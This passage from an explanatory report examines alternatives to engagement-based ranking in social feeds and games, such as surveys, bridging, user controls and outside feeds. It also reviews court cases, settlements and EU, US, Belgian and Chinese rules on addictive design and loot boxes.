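$$S(u,i) = \sum_a w_a P(a \mid u,i) + w_s\,\hat{y}(u,i) + w_q\,Q(i)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is a prediction of how user $u$ would answer a survey question about post $i$, such as "Is this post worth your time?" $Q$ is a quality rating that is the same for every viewer. YouTube uses its viewer surveys this way, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using such surveys. The company picks whom to ask at random, so the answers are less skewed towards the few very active people who produce a large share of likes and clicks.

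The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. If people find 40% of posts worth their time, a model that weak will usually predict a figure within about ten percentage points of that average, so it might give the garden photograph 50% and the quarrel about dogs 30%. With X's bonus for mutuals, the quarrel scored 0.991 and the photograph 0.35. To put the photograph first, the survey term would need a weight above $0.641/0.2 \approx 3.2$, more than six times the weight of a like, and the company can't determine from the survey whether that weight is right.

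Weak predictions of users' survey answers can still help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

Survey results depend heavily on the question asked. Nearly everyone gives a four or a five on a five-point scale, which is why YouTube has offered choices from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also choose a question for the answers it will produce. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. The company could then cite users' answers in support of a decision it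 already wanted to make.

Quality ratings come from paid raters, from models trained on their judgements, or from simple rules. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Workshop participants often found that low-quality posts drew more engagement, so favouring quality tends to cost a company something at first. Two long experiments suggest that it can pay later:

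| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed many quality terms for a random group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |

Companies typically run an A/B test for one or two weeks before launching a feature. A test that short would probably have led YouTube to reject its change and Facebook to approve the removal of its quality terms. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), former Meta employee Ravi Iyer says it is hard to convince anyone that something bad for today's metrics will be good in two years.

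These are only two cases, and the biggest effect at Facebook came from the terms that penalised clickbait and pages crammed with advertisements. People tire of those, so removing them benefits both users and the company. A company might not benefit from letting users stop for the night. According to Cunningham's essay *Ranking by engagement* (2023), executives care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement to get more daily users. But people can keep returning out of habit, even if they aren't satisfied.

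Companies could measure wellbeing directly, but ranking changes usually move it by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A test needs about 6,300 survey answers per version to detect an effect of 0.05 reliably, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general wellbeing. Narrower aims are more practical. One platform said that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that raising teenagers' general wellbeing was much harder.

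### Posts that opponents agree on

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. *Bridging Systems* (2023) illustrates a simple version in which the post that both parties like comes first and the most divisive post comes last.

Its best-known use is in choosing notes, not posts. Community Notes, which Twitter originally called Birdwatch, lets volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. *Birdwatch* (2022) describes the algorithm that decides which notes everybody sees. It models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

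$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of disagreement, often close to left and right, which the software works out from who rates what. What remains is $i_n$, the approval that the raters' side does not explain, and X shows the notes for which it is high.

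Suppose 80% of raters are on the left ($f_u = 1$) and 20% on the right ($f_u = -1$), with $\mu = 0.5$ and all raters equally generous. Every left-wing rater finds the first note helpful, and no right-wing rater does. Its average rating is 0.8, but $f_n = 0.5$ accounts for all of the difference from $\mu$, so $i_n$ is 0. 70% of each side find a second note helpful. Its average is 0.7, but its $i_n$ is 0.2, so it ranks above the first note, which only the larger side found helpful.

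In surveys, people with varied political views found the notes this method picked more helpful than those picked by a method without bridging. In January 2025 Meta ended its partnership with American fact-checkers and replaced them with its own notes programme, according to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025).

Companies have been slower to rank posts this way. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) describes a trial in which some Community Notes contributors rated posts that had early likes. Social Media Today reports that X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach but might later help it spotlight posts that users agree on. An internal Facebook study in 2020 gives some reason to expect such ranking to work, since it found that comments with a politically mixed audience were much better than those that appealed to one side. But in the six-month experiment by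 Stray and colleagues, the most similar ranking, Diverse Approval, had no clear effect on polarisation by itself and reduced time spent on X.

Bridging can promote a mistake that both parties share, and posts from a third group that both parties dislike never do well. A feed that rewarded any agreement might also lose most of its political posts, because the parties can agree on non-political topics such as kittens. Diverse Approval avoided that loss by replacing political posts only with other posts about politics or social issues.

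Language models make it possible to rank posts by values that users choose. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a system by Kolluri and colleagues that scores posts on 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness, and lets people re-rank their feeds by them. Users set how much each value counts, but the model's scores determine which posts rank as wise. People may also ask for a feed they admire and then ignore it.

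### "Not interested"

Most feeds already have a button for rejecting a post. Facebook's "Show less" button lowers the scores of a post and similar ones only temporarily, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) says the company has since renamed the button "Not interested".

Audits of YouTube's "Not interested" button give conflicting estimates of how well it works. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) used data from more than 20,000 volunteers and estimated that pressing it prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43%. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu et al., 2024) used automated accounts and found that the button removed 88% of unwanted recommendations from the home page. Those accounts had simple, artificial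 histories, which may be easier to correct than years of a real person's viewing. In the same study, 44% of the people surveyed didn't know the button existed.

A negative feedback button can help other users more than the person who presses it. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when it trained a model on that feedback to predict dislikes and used the model in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Organised groups can abuse these signals by reporting or rejecting posts to bury them, so some platforms limit how much the signals count.

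### Asking in words

Since late 2025, several companies have let people describe what they want to see. Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for its short videos that December. The feature shows users a summary of their interests and lets them type in topics (Arab News, *Instagram users given new algorithm controls*, 2025). By June 2026, it also covered the main feed.

Threads followed in February with "Dear Algo". When a user writes a public post beginning with those words, their feed adjusts for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Others can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. In June Threads added private requests that last one, three or seven days (Сизов, *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* ["The next step in the evolution of social networks"], 2026). YouTube began letting users create several custom feeds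 in August (Hutchinson, *YouTube enables users to create multiple custom feeds*, 2026). Facebook added a chatbot for changing interests in October (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026).

*CTRL-Rec* (2025) shows how an ordinary recommender can use a person's typed request without a language model reading every post for every user. A language model first judges how well many sample items fit sample requests. Smaller models then learn to imitate those judgements by turning requests and items into lists of numbers. When someone types "funny and witty but not mean", the system converts the request once, compares it with the stored numbers for each item, and adds the result to the recommender's score for that item. It can also use the request to fetch posts that the engagement model would not have considered.

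Good requests are hard to write. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that people often overlook gaps and awkward cases. For example, someone who bans politics may still want to know that her polling station has moved. The researchers developed an interview that takes users through such cases before it builds the feed. *PILOT* (2025) instead turns a request into proposed rules, which take effect only if the user accepts them.

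The commercial tools mainly let users choose topics. A user who asks Threads for more baseball may still get the baseball posts most likely to keep her on the app, and one who wants less stressful news permanently has to repeat the request every week. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) describes the tools as a way for companies to boost engagement. Meta reported this effect from another control, saying in *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* (2025) that people who save reels get a more tailored feed and that watch time has risen as a result.

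Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, seems to see it as a problem that people feel less in control as software gets better at predicting what they want. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces a post from his account making this observation. When he previewed easier ways to reach the topic controls in June, the most popular replies were from users who simply wanted to see posts from the people they followed, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026).

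### Why defaults matter more

On most platforms, at most a few per cent of users use any controls other than following accounts. Making a control more visible can increase its use, by as much as ten times on one platform.

Meta's tests with hidden like counts show how much the default matters. When people had to choose to hide the counts, 0.72% did, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Few of those people can have felt strongly about it, or more would have hidden the counts themselves. A company that wants most of its users to have a better feed therefore has to change the default feed.

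### Feeds from somebody else

Another option is to let outsiders rank the posts. The platform would supply the posts, and users would choose a ranking made by a newspaper, a charity or a hobbyist. Bluesky already works this way. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* argues that the European Union should push large platforms towards this model, because the non-personalised feeds they offer are hard to find or don't stay on.

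An outside provider doesn't lose advertising money when people leave early, which removes one reason to keep them scrolling. But it still has to pay for its servers, and if it did so through advertising, it would have the same incentive as Instagram. It would also need some information about its users, so people would be trusting another company with their reading habits. People who never open the settings menu won't choose a provider at all.

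### Retraining the recommender together

Users can also change a feed without the company's help by agreeing on what to click. Readers on TikTok have organised to engage with books by marginalised authors, hoping that the app will recommend those books more widely. Fedorova and colleagues worked out when this should succeed.

In their model, a recommender can't learn every user's opinion of every book, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings and uses them to estimate the rest. If most readers like bestsellers and a few like niche books, the niche pattern may be too weak to keep, and the system then recommends bestsellers to everybody. Fans of bestsellers can fix this by rating a niche book higher than they think it deserves. Their ratings have to be high enough for the system to keep the niche pattern, but not so high that it wrongly classifies them as niche readers and gives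 them worse recommendations.

The researchers tried this in a simulation with young-adult books from Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. They had 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books add niche titles to their shelves. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved substantially, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Real campaigns are unlikely to recruit close to 80%. The model also implies that people who click as a protest benefit a platform that values engagement, because their clicks add activity. A network of bots could use the same method to promote its owner's products.

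### What games could do

Game companies have more ways than feeds do of letting people stop, but there is much less evidence about whether they work.

Time limits have the best support, though the evidence comes from phones. The limits that Allcott and colleagues tested cut use of social media apps by 16%. Spending limits look less promising. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, randomly prompted some Finnish online gamblers to set a deposit limit. Prompted gamblers were more likely to set one, but they lost about as much money as the others. A limit has no effect if people set it above what they would have spent anyway.

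Disclosing the odds of a loot box seems to have only a modest effect. *Opening Pandora's Loot Box* (Xiao, Fraser and Newall, 2022) surveyed players in China, where games have to publish the odds. About 85% of loot-box buyers had seen them, and 19% of those said they had spent less as a result. In Gan's model, the naive buyer knows the chance is 1% but gives it too much weight, which may explain why disclosure has so little effect. A notice that the prize costs $200 on average might work better. Epic Games went further in 2019 and began showing players of one mode of Fortnite what was in its random packs before they paid, which removes the gamble.

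Designers can also build in places to stop. Finishing a chapter or a day's tasks gives players a natural moment to leave, provided they don't lose a streak by staying away. World of Warcraft gives characters a temporary bonus after their players have been logged out for a while. Players therefore lose less by taking a break, but the bonus also gives them a reason to come back.

The most thorough change is to earn money in a way that doesn't depend on engagement. A studio that sells a game once for $40 gets the same amount whether the buyer plays for ten hours or a thousand, though it still needs good reviews. Subscriptions still give companies a reason to seek engagement, because subscribers can cancel. Apple Arcade charges a monthly fee and allows neither advertisements nor in-game purchases, so its games can't sell loot boxes. But Bloomberg reported in 2020 that Apple had dropped some games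 in development because it wanted ones that would hold players' attention for longer.

### What companies have kept

Any metric that replaces engagement is also a proxy for users' interests, and people will learn to exploit it. If a feed rewards posts that people on opposing sides like, marketers will write posts that offend nobody. A company can slow this by using several signals and checking them against one another, but that takes staff and long experiments, while a rival can spend the same money making its feed harder to leave.

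Competition can also cancel the benefit to users. If Instagram's feed led people to stop scrolling twenty minutes earlier, many might open TikTok instead, as the people who left Instagram in 2020 turned to other apps. Spending can also fall, as it did at Roblox after the company switched to optimising for longer-term retention.

Most of the changes that have lasted help retention or cost little. YouTube and Facebook regularly use surveys and quality ratings, and Pinterest has explained in Social Media Today why it uses signals beyond engagement. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to boost political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health posts differently. X still runs Community Notes. Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists a chronological feed, hidden words, a 30-day pause on suggested posts, daily time reminders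 and a sleep mode that silences notifications. Users have to find and switch on nearly all of these controls.

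## What have courts and regulators required of feeds and games?

Companies have mostly kept the changes that helped retention or cost them little, so bigger changes may have to come from courts and legislatures. Most of the changes that courts and legislatures have secured so far concern things like notifications, autoplay and the hours when teenagers can log in, and few affect how a feed chooses its posts.

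### Two verdicts against Meta

A young woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, sued Meta and Google in Los Angeles, claiming that the design of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Beijing Business Today's *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (2026) ("The EU hems in algorithmic addiction") reports testimony that she spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager. She said beauty filters and recommended posts had made her increasingly anxious about her looks, and she later developed body dysmorphia and depression. In March 2026 the jury found both companies liable and awarded her $6 million. The court upheld the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July.

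The verdict does not require either company to change its product. Meta takes in $6 million about every twelve minutes, so one such award is no reason to redesign Instagram. But Kaley's was a test case for many similar claims. Ten thousand awards of that size would cost $60 billion, nearly as much as Meta's quarterly revenue, and a company facing that risk might decide some features aren't worth keeping. The jury had to decide what happened to one person, so the small average effects found in experiments don't show that its verdict was wrong.

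In a separate case, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe children were on its platforms. A judge then made an order worth $567 million but declined to require changes to Meta's algorithms. Some of the design changes in that case resemble those Meta later accepted in a national settlement, according to *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026).

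### Is a feed the company's own speech?

American companies have two main legal defences for their feeds. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If somebody libels a dentist on Facebook, the dentist can sue the author but not Meta. Companies argue that Section 230 should also cover choosing which posts to show, because that is part of publishing them. Lawyers for people like Kaley try to get around this defence by suing over the product's design, arguing that features such as autoplay and late-night notifications do harm whatever the posts contain.

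Design can change people's behaviour even when the content stays the same. When Schaffner and colleagues turned off autoplay for Netflix users, the users watched less, although the same shows were available. Critics of these lawsuits argue that any harm must come from the posts, because nobody would scroll for hours through dull ones. They are partly right, since autoplay needs something worth watching. The Netflix result also doesn't establish how much of one person's illness was caused by design, as a court might need to know.

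The other defence is the First Amendment, which protects free speech against laws and court orders. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it moderates posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it picks which letters to print. The court left open whether a platform also expresses itself through a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

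A company cannot easily argue both that its feed is its own speech and that Section 230 protects it, because Section 230 covers only other people's posts. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in Anderson v. TikTok (2024) and allowed part of a mother's lawsuit to go ahead. Her ten-year-old daughter had died after TikTok showed her a video of a "blackout challenge".

California's law on "addictive feeds", SB 976, affects ranking more directly than either verdict. It stops platforms from showing minors a feed based on their past behaviour unless a parent agrees, according to *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also limits minors' default feed to an hour a day, and by 2027 companies must assess whether each user is a minor. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked Judge Edward Davila to suspend these rules, and he refused on 5 August 2026.

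Davila wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In his view, a company makes a moral judgement when it bans posts promoting self-harm, but not when it shows cat videos because its software predicts that people will watch them.

Real feeds don't reflect their users' values and preferences very accurately. X's feed promoted values that its users didn't share, and Twitter's showed people political posts they would rather not have seen. Facebook also made a choice when it gave comments far more points than likes. But an inaccurate feed doesn't necessarily express an opinion, and if a company chooses its weights only because they keep people scrolling, Davila's main point still holds. His reasoning gives more protection to a feed that ranks posts by quality or civility, because that requires a view about which posts are better.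 Lawmakers who followed his reasoning could restrict ranking by engagement and leave companies free to try other methods.

The ruling is not final, because Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked another part of SB 976, which would have hidden like counts from minors by default, for restricting speech based on its content. The court let most of the law stand.

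### What Meta agreed to change

In a settlement, a company can agree to changes that a state might not be able to impose. On 26 August 2026, days into a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. Jackson puts the cost at about three months of Meta's profit.

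The settlement requires Meta to limit teenagers' access to Instagram and Facebook at night, cap their daily use, and send them fewer notifications at night and during school hours. Meta must also turn autoplay off and hide like counts by default, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and show prompts to take a break. Teenagers will be able to switch to a chronological feed, but both apps will keep infinite scroll.

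The chronological feed will probably make the least difference. Teenagers have to switch it on, and few users change default settings. It also replaces only the home feed. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that this was "a major missed opportunity". She would have preferred that users could build a feed from topics and people they choose, because few people like a purely chronological one.

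Teenagers don't have to turn the time limits on, but a teenager who can't open Instagram at night can still open TikTok. The settlement partly addresses this by making about $5 billion of the money due only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. If they do, Meta will also lengthen its night-time block and tighten its daily limit. This condition suits Meta, which would otherwise lose users to its rivals. It could also help teenagers who would happily log off if their friends did.

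To apply any of these terms, Meta has to know which users are teenagers, and it has a year to start distinguishing children under 13, teenagers and adults to a required level of accuracy. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that this will mean collecting more data about everybody. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to fix it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding and the public is unlikely to see the reports. The auditor's job is to check how Meta carries out the settlement, so nobody is required to assess whether the feed itself is good for teenagers.

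Some critics think the states got too little. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies on parents to police products that companies should have made safe. Other critics think the states got terms that no court would have let them impose, such as hidden like counts, a requirement of SB 976 that a court blocked. Ruane doubts that anybody can challenge the terms, even the teenagers whose access they restrict, because Meta agreed to them voluntarily. Individuals and school districts can still sue Meta.

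### Europe's rules on recommender systems

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that ranks content without profiling, meaning without relying on what the company has inferred about the user. The act doesn't require platforms to make this version the default.

A company can offer a non-personalised feed, as required, and still make it hard to use. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the personalised feed. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to keep a user's choice of feed when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. The order didn't change how either feed ranks posts.

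The Act also requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their designs. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act, preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached it. The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok might have to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender.

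Those changes would go much further than Meta's settlement and would apply to adults too. But a preliminary finding is an accusation, and TikTok rejected this one. A company can respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it. The Commission opened a similar case about Facebook and Instagram in 2024 and has brought proceedings against Snapchat.

### The Digital Fairness Act's off switch

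On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's 2005 law on unfair commercial practices. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes this proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, as the first EU legislative texts with "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The European Parliament and the member states can still change both.

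Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. These include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks, notifications the user did nothing to trigger, and some chatbots that simulate a relationship. The European Commission could add to the list. Switching these features off would not change how posts are ranked, because they determine only how posts are delivered and what draws people back.

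The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everybody. It rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt businesses and consumers' experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group that wanted stronger rules, and fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people blamed the law. She also worries that companies will argue that a manipulative feature is lawful because users could have turned it off.

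Her argument about defaults is strong, because so few people use most controls. The Commission also has a point, because many participants in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and some of them presumably like autoplay. A company could instead ask each user once whether they want it, with neither answer selected in advance, and keep to the answer. That would take people a few seconds, and they wouldn't have to find a menu.

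Public support for binding rules on addictive design looks high. In the Commission's consultation, 70% of respondents wanted them, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. Of those who favoured EU action, 58% wanted such features off by default. But the respondents may not be typical Europeans. They volunteered, and many came through a campaign to stop companies shutting down old games, as EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports.

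The Commission estimates that the whole proposal would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of time they would otherwise lose. Beijing Business Today reports that it would cost businesses an estimated €678 million a year, about a twentieth as much. The comparison depends on which hours count as lost. Allcott and colleagues attributed less than a third of app use to self-control problems, so an estimate that counted all scrolling as lost time would be far too high.

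#### Staying on as a consumer decision

The draft also counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Consumer law is easiest to apply when a trick leads somebody to buy something, but the draft makes clear that a trick that keeps somebody scrolling for another hour can be unlawful even if they spend nothing.

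Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. The existing Digital Services Act has a similar ban but covers only online platforms and excludes practices covered by other consumer law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. A blacklist would prohibit ten practices outright, including fake notifications and repeatedly asking people to reverse a decision.

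Neither the blacklist nor the off switch clearly covers the kinds of influence that are hardest to see. When Ana carries on after a match arranged to keep her playing, she is making a transactional decision. A lawyer could argue that the company manipulated her by hiding the reason for the match, but a court might say that choosing an opponent isn't part of an interface.

The draft may not cover the offer that Eva sees after five straight losses. It protects people whose judgement is impaired by a "specific misfortune or circumstance", but only if that circumstance is grave enough, and losing at a game probably isn't. Another article restricts personalised prices only when they are likely to cause harm and the company is reasonably certain that the buyer is a minor or vulnerable. Eva's best argument would be the general ban on manipulation, and she would need evidence of how the company timed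 the offer.

### Loot boxes and pay-to-win

The proposal is stricter about selling things to minors. Its rules for them would apply when a game is aimed at under-18s or the company is reasonably certain that a player is one. Petrov describes what would change:

| | Adults | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Paid loot boxes and card packs | Allowed, with odds shown and a way to switch them off | Banned |
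| Paying to win or to progress | Allowed | Banned |
| Paid coins and gems | Allowed, with prices in real money | Off until a parent approves |

Some games include obstacles so that the studio can sell a way past them. The ban on paying to progress would let studios keep these obstacles but stop them from charging teenagers to skip them. Switching off loot boxes would protect adults from a later impulse to buy one, which disclosing the odds alone doesn't do.

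Two industry groups, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate". They read it as treating every game rated below 18 as aimed at children. Since June 2026, Europe's rating body, PEGI, has given games that sell random items a rating of at least 16. On the groups' reading, a football game rated 16 would therefore have to drop its card packs or seek an 18 rating. Even with an 18 rating, its publisher couldn't sell packs to players it knew were under 18.

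The German industry association also objects that the same bans would apply to 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds. The objection is fair, since a 17-year-old with a job can judge a purchase better than a child in primary school. The draft also leaves practical questions open, such as what a game should do when adults and teenagers play together. The claim that free games can't survive without loot boxes is weaker, because Brawl Stars and Overwatch 2 dropped them and stayed free. But some games depend more on selling progress, and the second ban could cost them more than the first.

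European law already often prohibits deceptive design, but Domínguez de Olazábal says the practices spread because regulators had to prove unfairness case by case. According to EPC, a 2024 Commission review estimated that harmful online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The new rules would apply 12 months after the Act came into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers a short time to redesign so many interfaces.

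The Parliament seems likely to support such rules. In November 2025 it voted 483 to 92 for a resolution asking the Commission to address addictive design and loot boxes in the Act, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*.

### American cases against game companies

The United States has no federal law on loot boxes, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer regulator, has relied on general rules against deceiving people and collecting children's data. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million. Of that, $245 million was for refunds, because the FTC said Fortnite's buttons led players to buy things by accident, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. The other $275 million was a penalty over children's privacy.

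The settlement bars Epic from charging players without their clear consent and requires it to keep voice and text chat off by default for children and teenagers. Epic can still choose opponents, items and offers as it likes.

In January 2025, the publisher of Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million after the FTC accused it of misleading players about the odds of winning rare loot-box prizes and what they cost. Under the settlement, it may not sell loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent. It must also publish the odds and exchange rates, and let people buy loot boxes directly with real money, not just through several layers of virtual currency. Players can then see what each draw costs, but the odds stay the same, so a prize that cost $200 on average to win will still cost that much.

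### Belgium's ban and China's limits

In 2018, Belgium's gambling regulator decided that paid loot boxes were gambling and that companies couldn't sell them without a licence. EA stopped selling the currency for FIFA's card packs there, and Nintendo withdrew two mobile games. But *Breaking Ban* (Xiao, 2023) found that 82 of Belgium's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games still made money from random rewards.

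Xiao's count shows that the regulator didn't enforce the ban well. It doesn't show whether Belgians spent less on loot boxes, because nobody compared their spending before and after the ban. Some of the companies that obeyed were large, so the ban may have removed a good deal of spending even though most games didn't change. Xiao warned that weak enforcement lets companies that ignore the law take customers from those that obey it. The EU proposal would face the same enforcement problem with thousands of small mobile games.

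China has limited children's playing time. In 2019 it restricted under-18s to 90 minutes on most days and banned play at night. In 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies enforce the limits by checking players' real names and locking accounts that belong to minors. The limits don't require companies to change how the games are designed.

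Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested the 2019 limits in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, using records of more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion accounts in China. After the limits began, an account was 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in a given week. But the records didn't identify players' ages, and the limits didn't apply to adults, so a fall in heavy play among children might not have shown up in the total.

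The stricter 2021 rule reduced play on accounts registered to minors. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that these accounts made up 0.7% of the time people spent on its games in China that September, down from 6.4% a year earlier. Some minors had presumably stopped playing, while others may have borrowed a parent's account, and we can't tell from Tencent's figure how many did each.

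Other governments are trying to keep younger teenagers off social media. Britain plans to follow Australia in barring under-16s, and its ban could take effect in spring 2027. France's parliament voted in July 2026 to bar under-15s, but the Constitutional Council stopped the law over concerns about free expression, privacy and age checks, Beijing Business Today reports. These bans don't require platforms to change their feeds for the people who still use them, including teenagers who get round the age checks.

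China came close to regulating the reward systems for adults as well. In December 2023 its games regulator published draft rules that would have banned rewards for logging in every day and for spending on consecutive days, and required games to cap how much players could pay in. Tencent's shares fell by about 12% that day and NetEase's by about a quarter. The regulator removed the draft from its website the following month.
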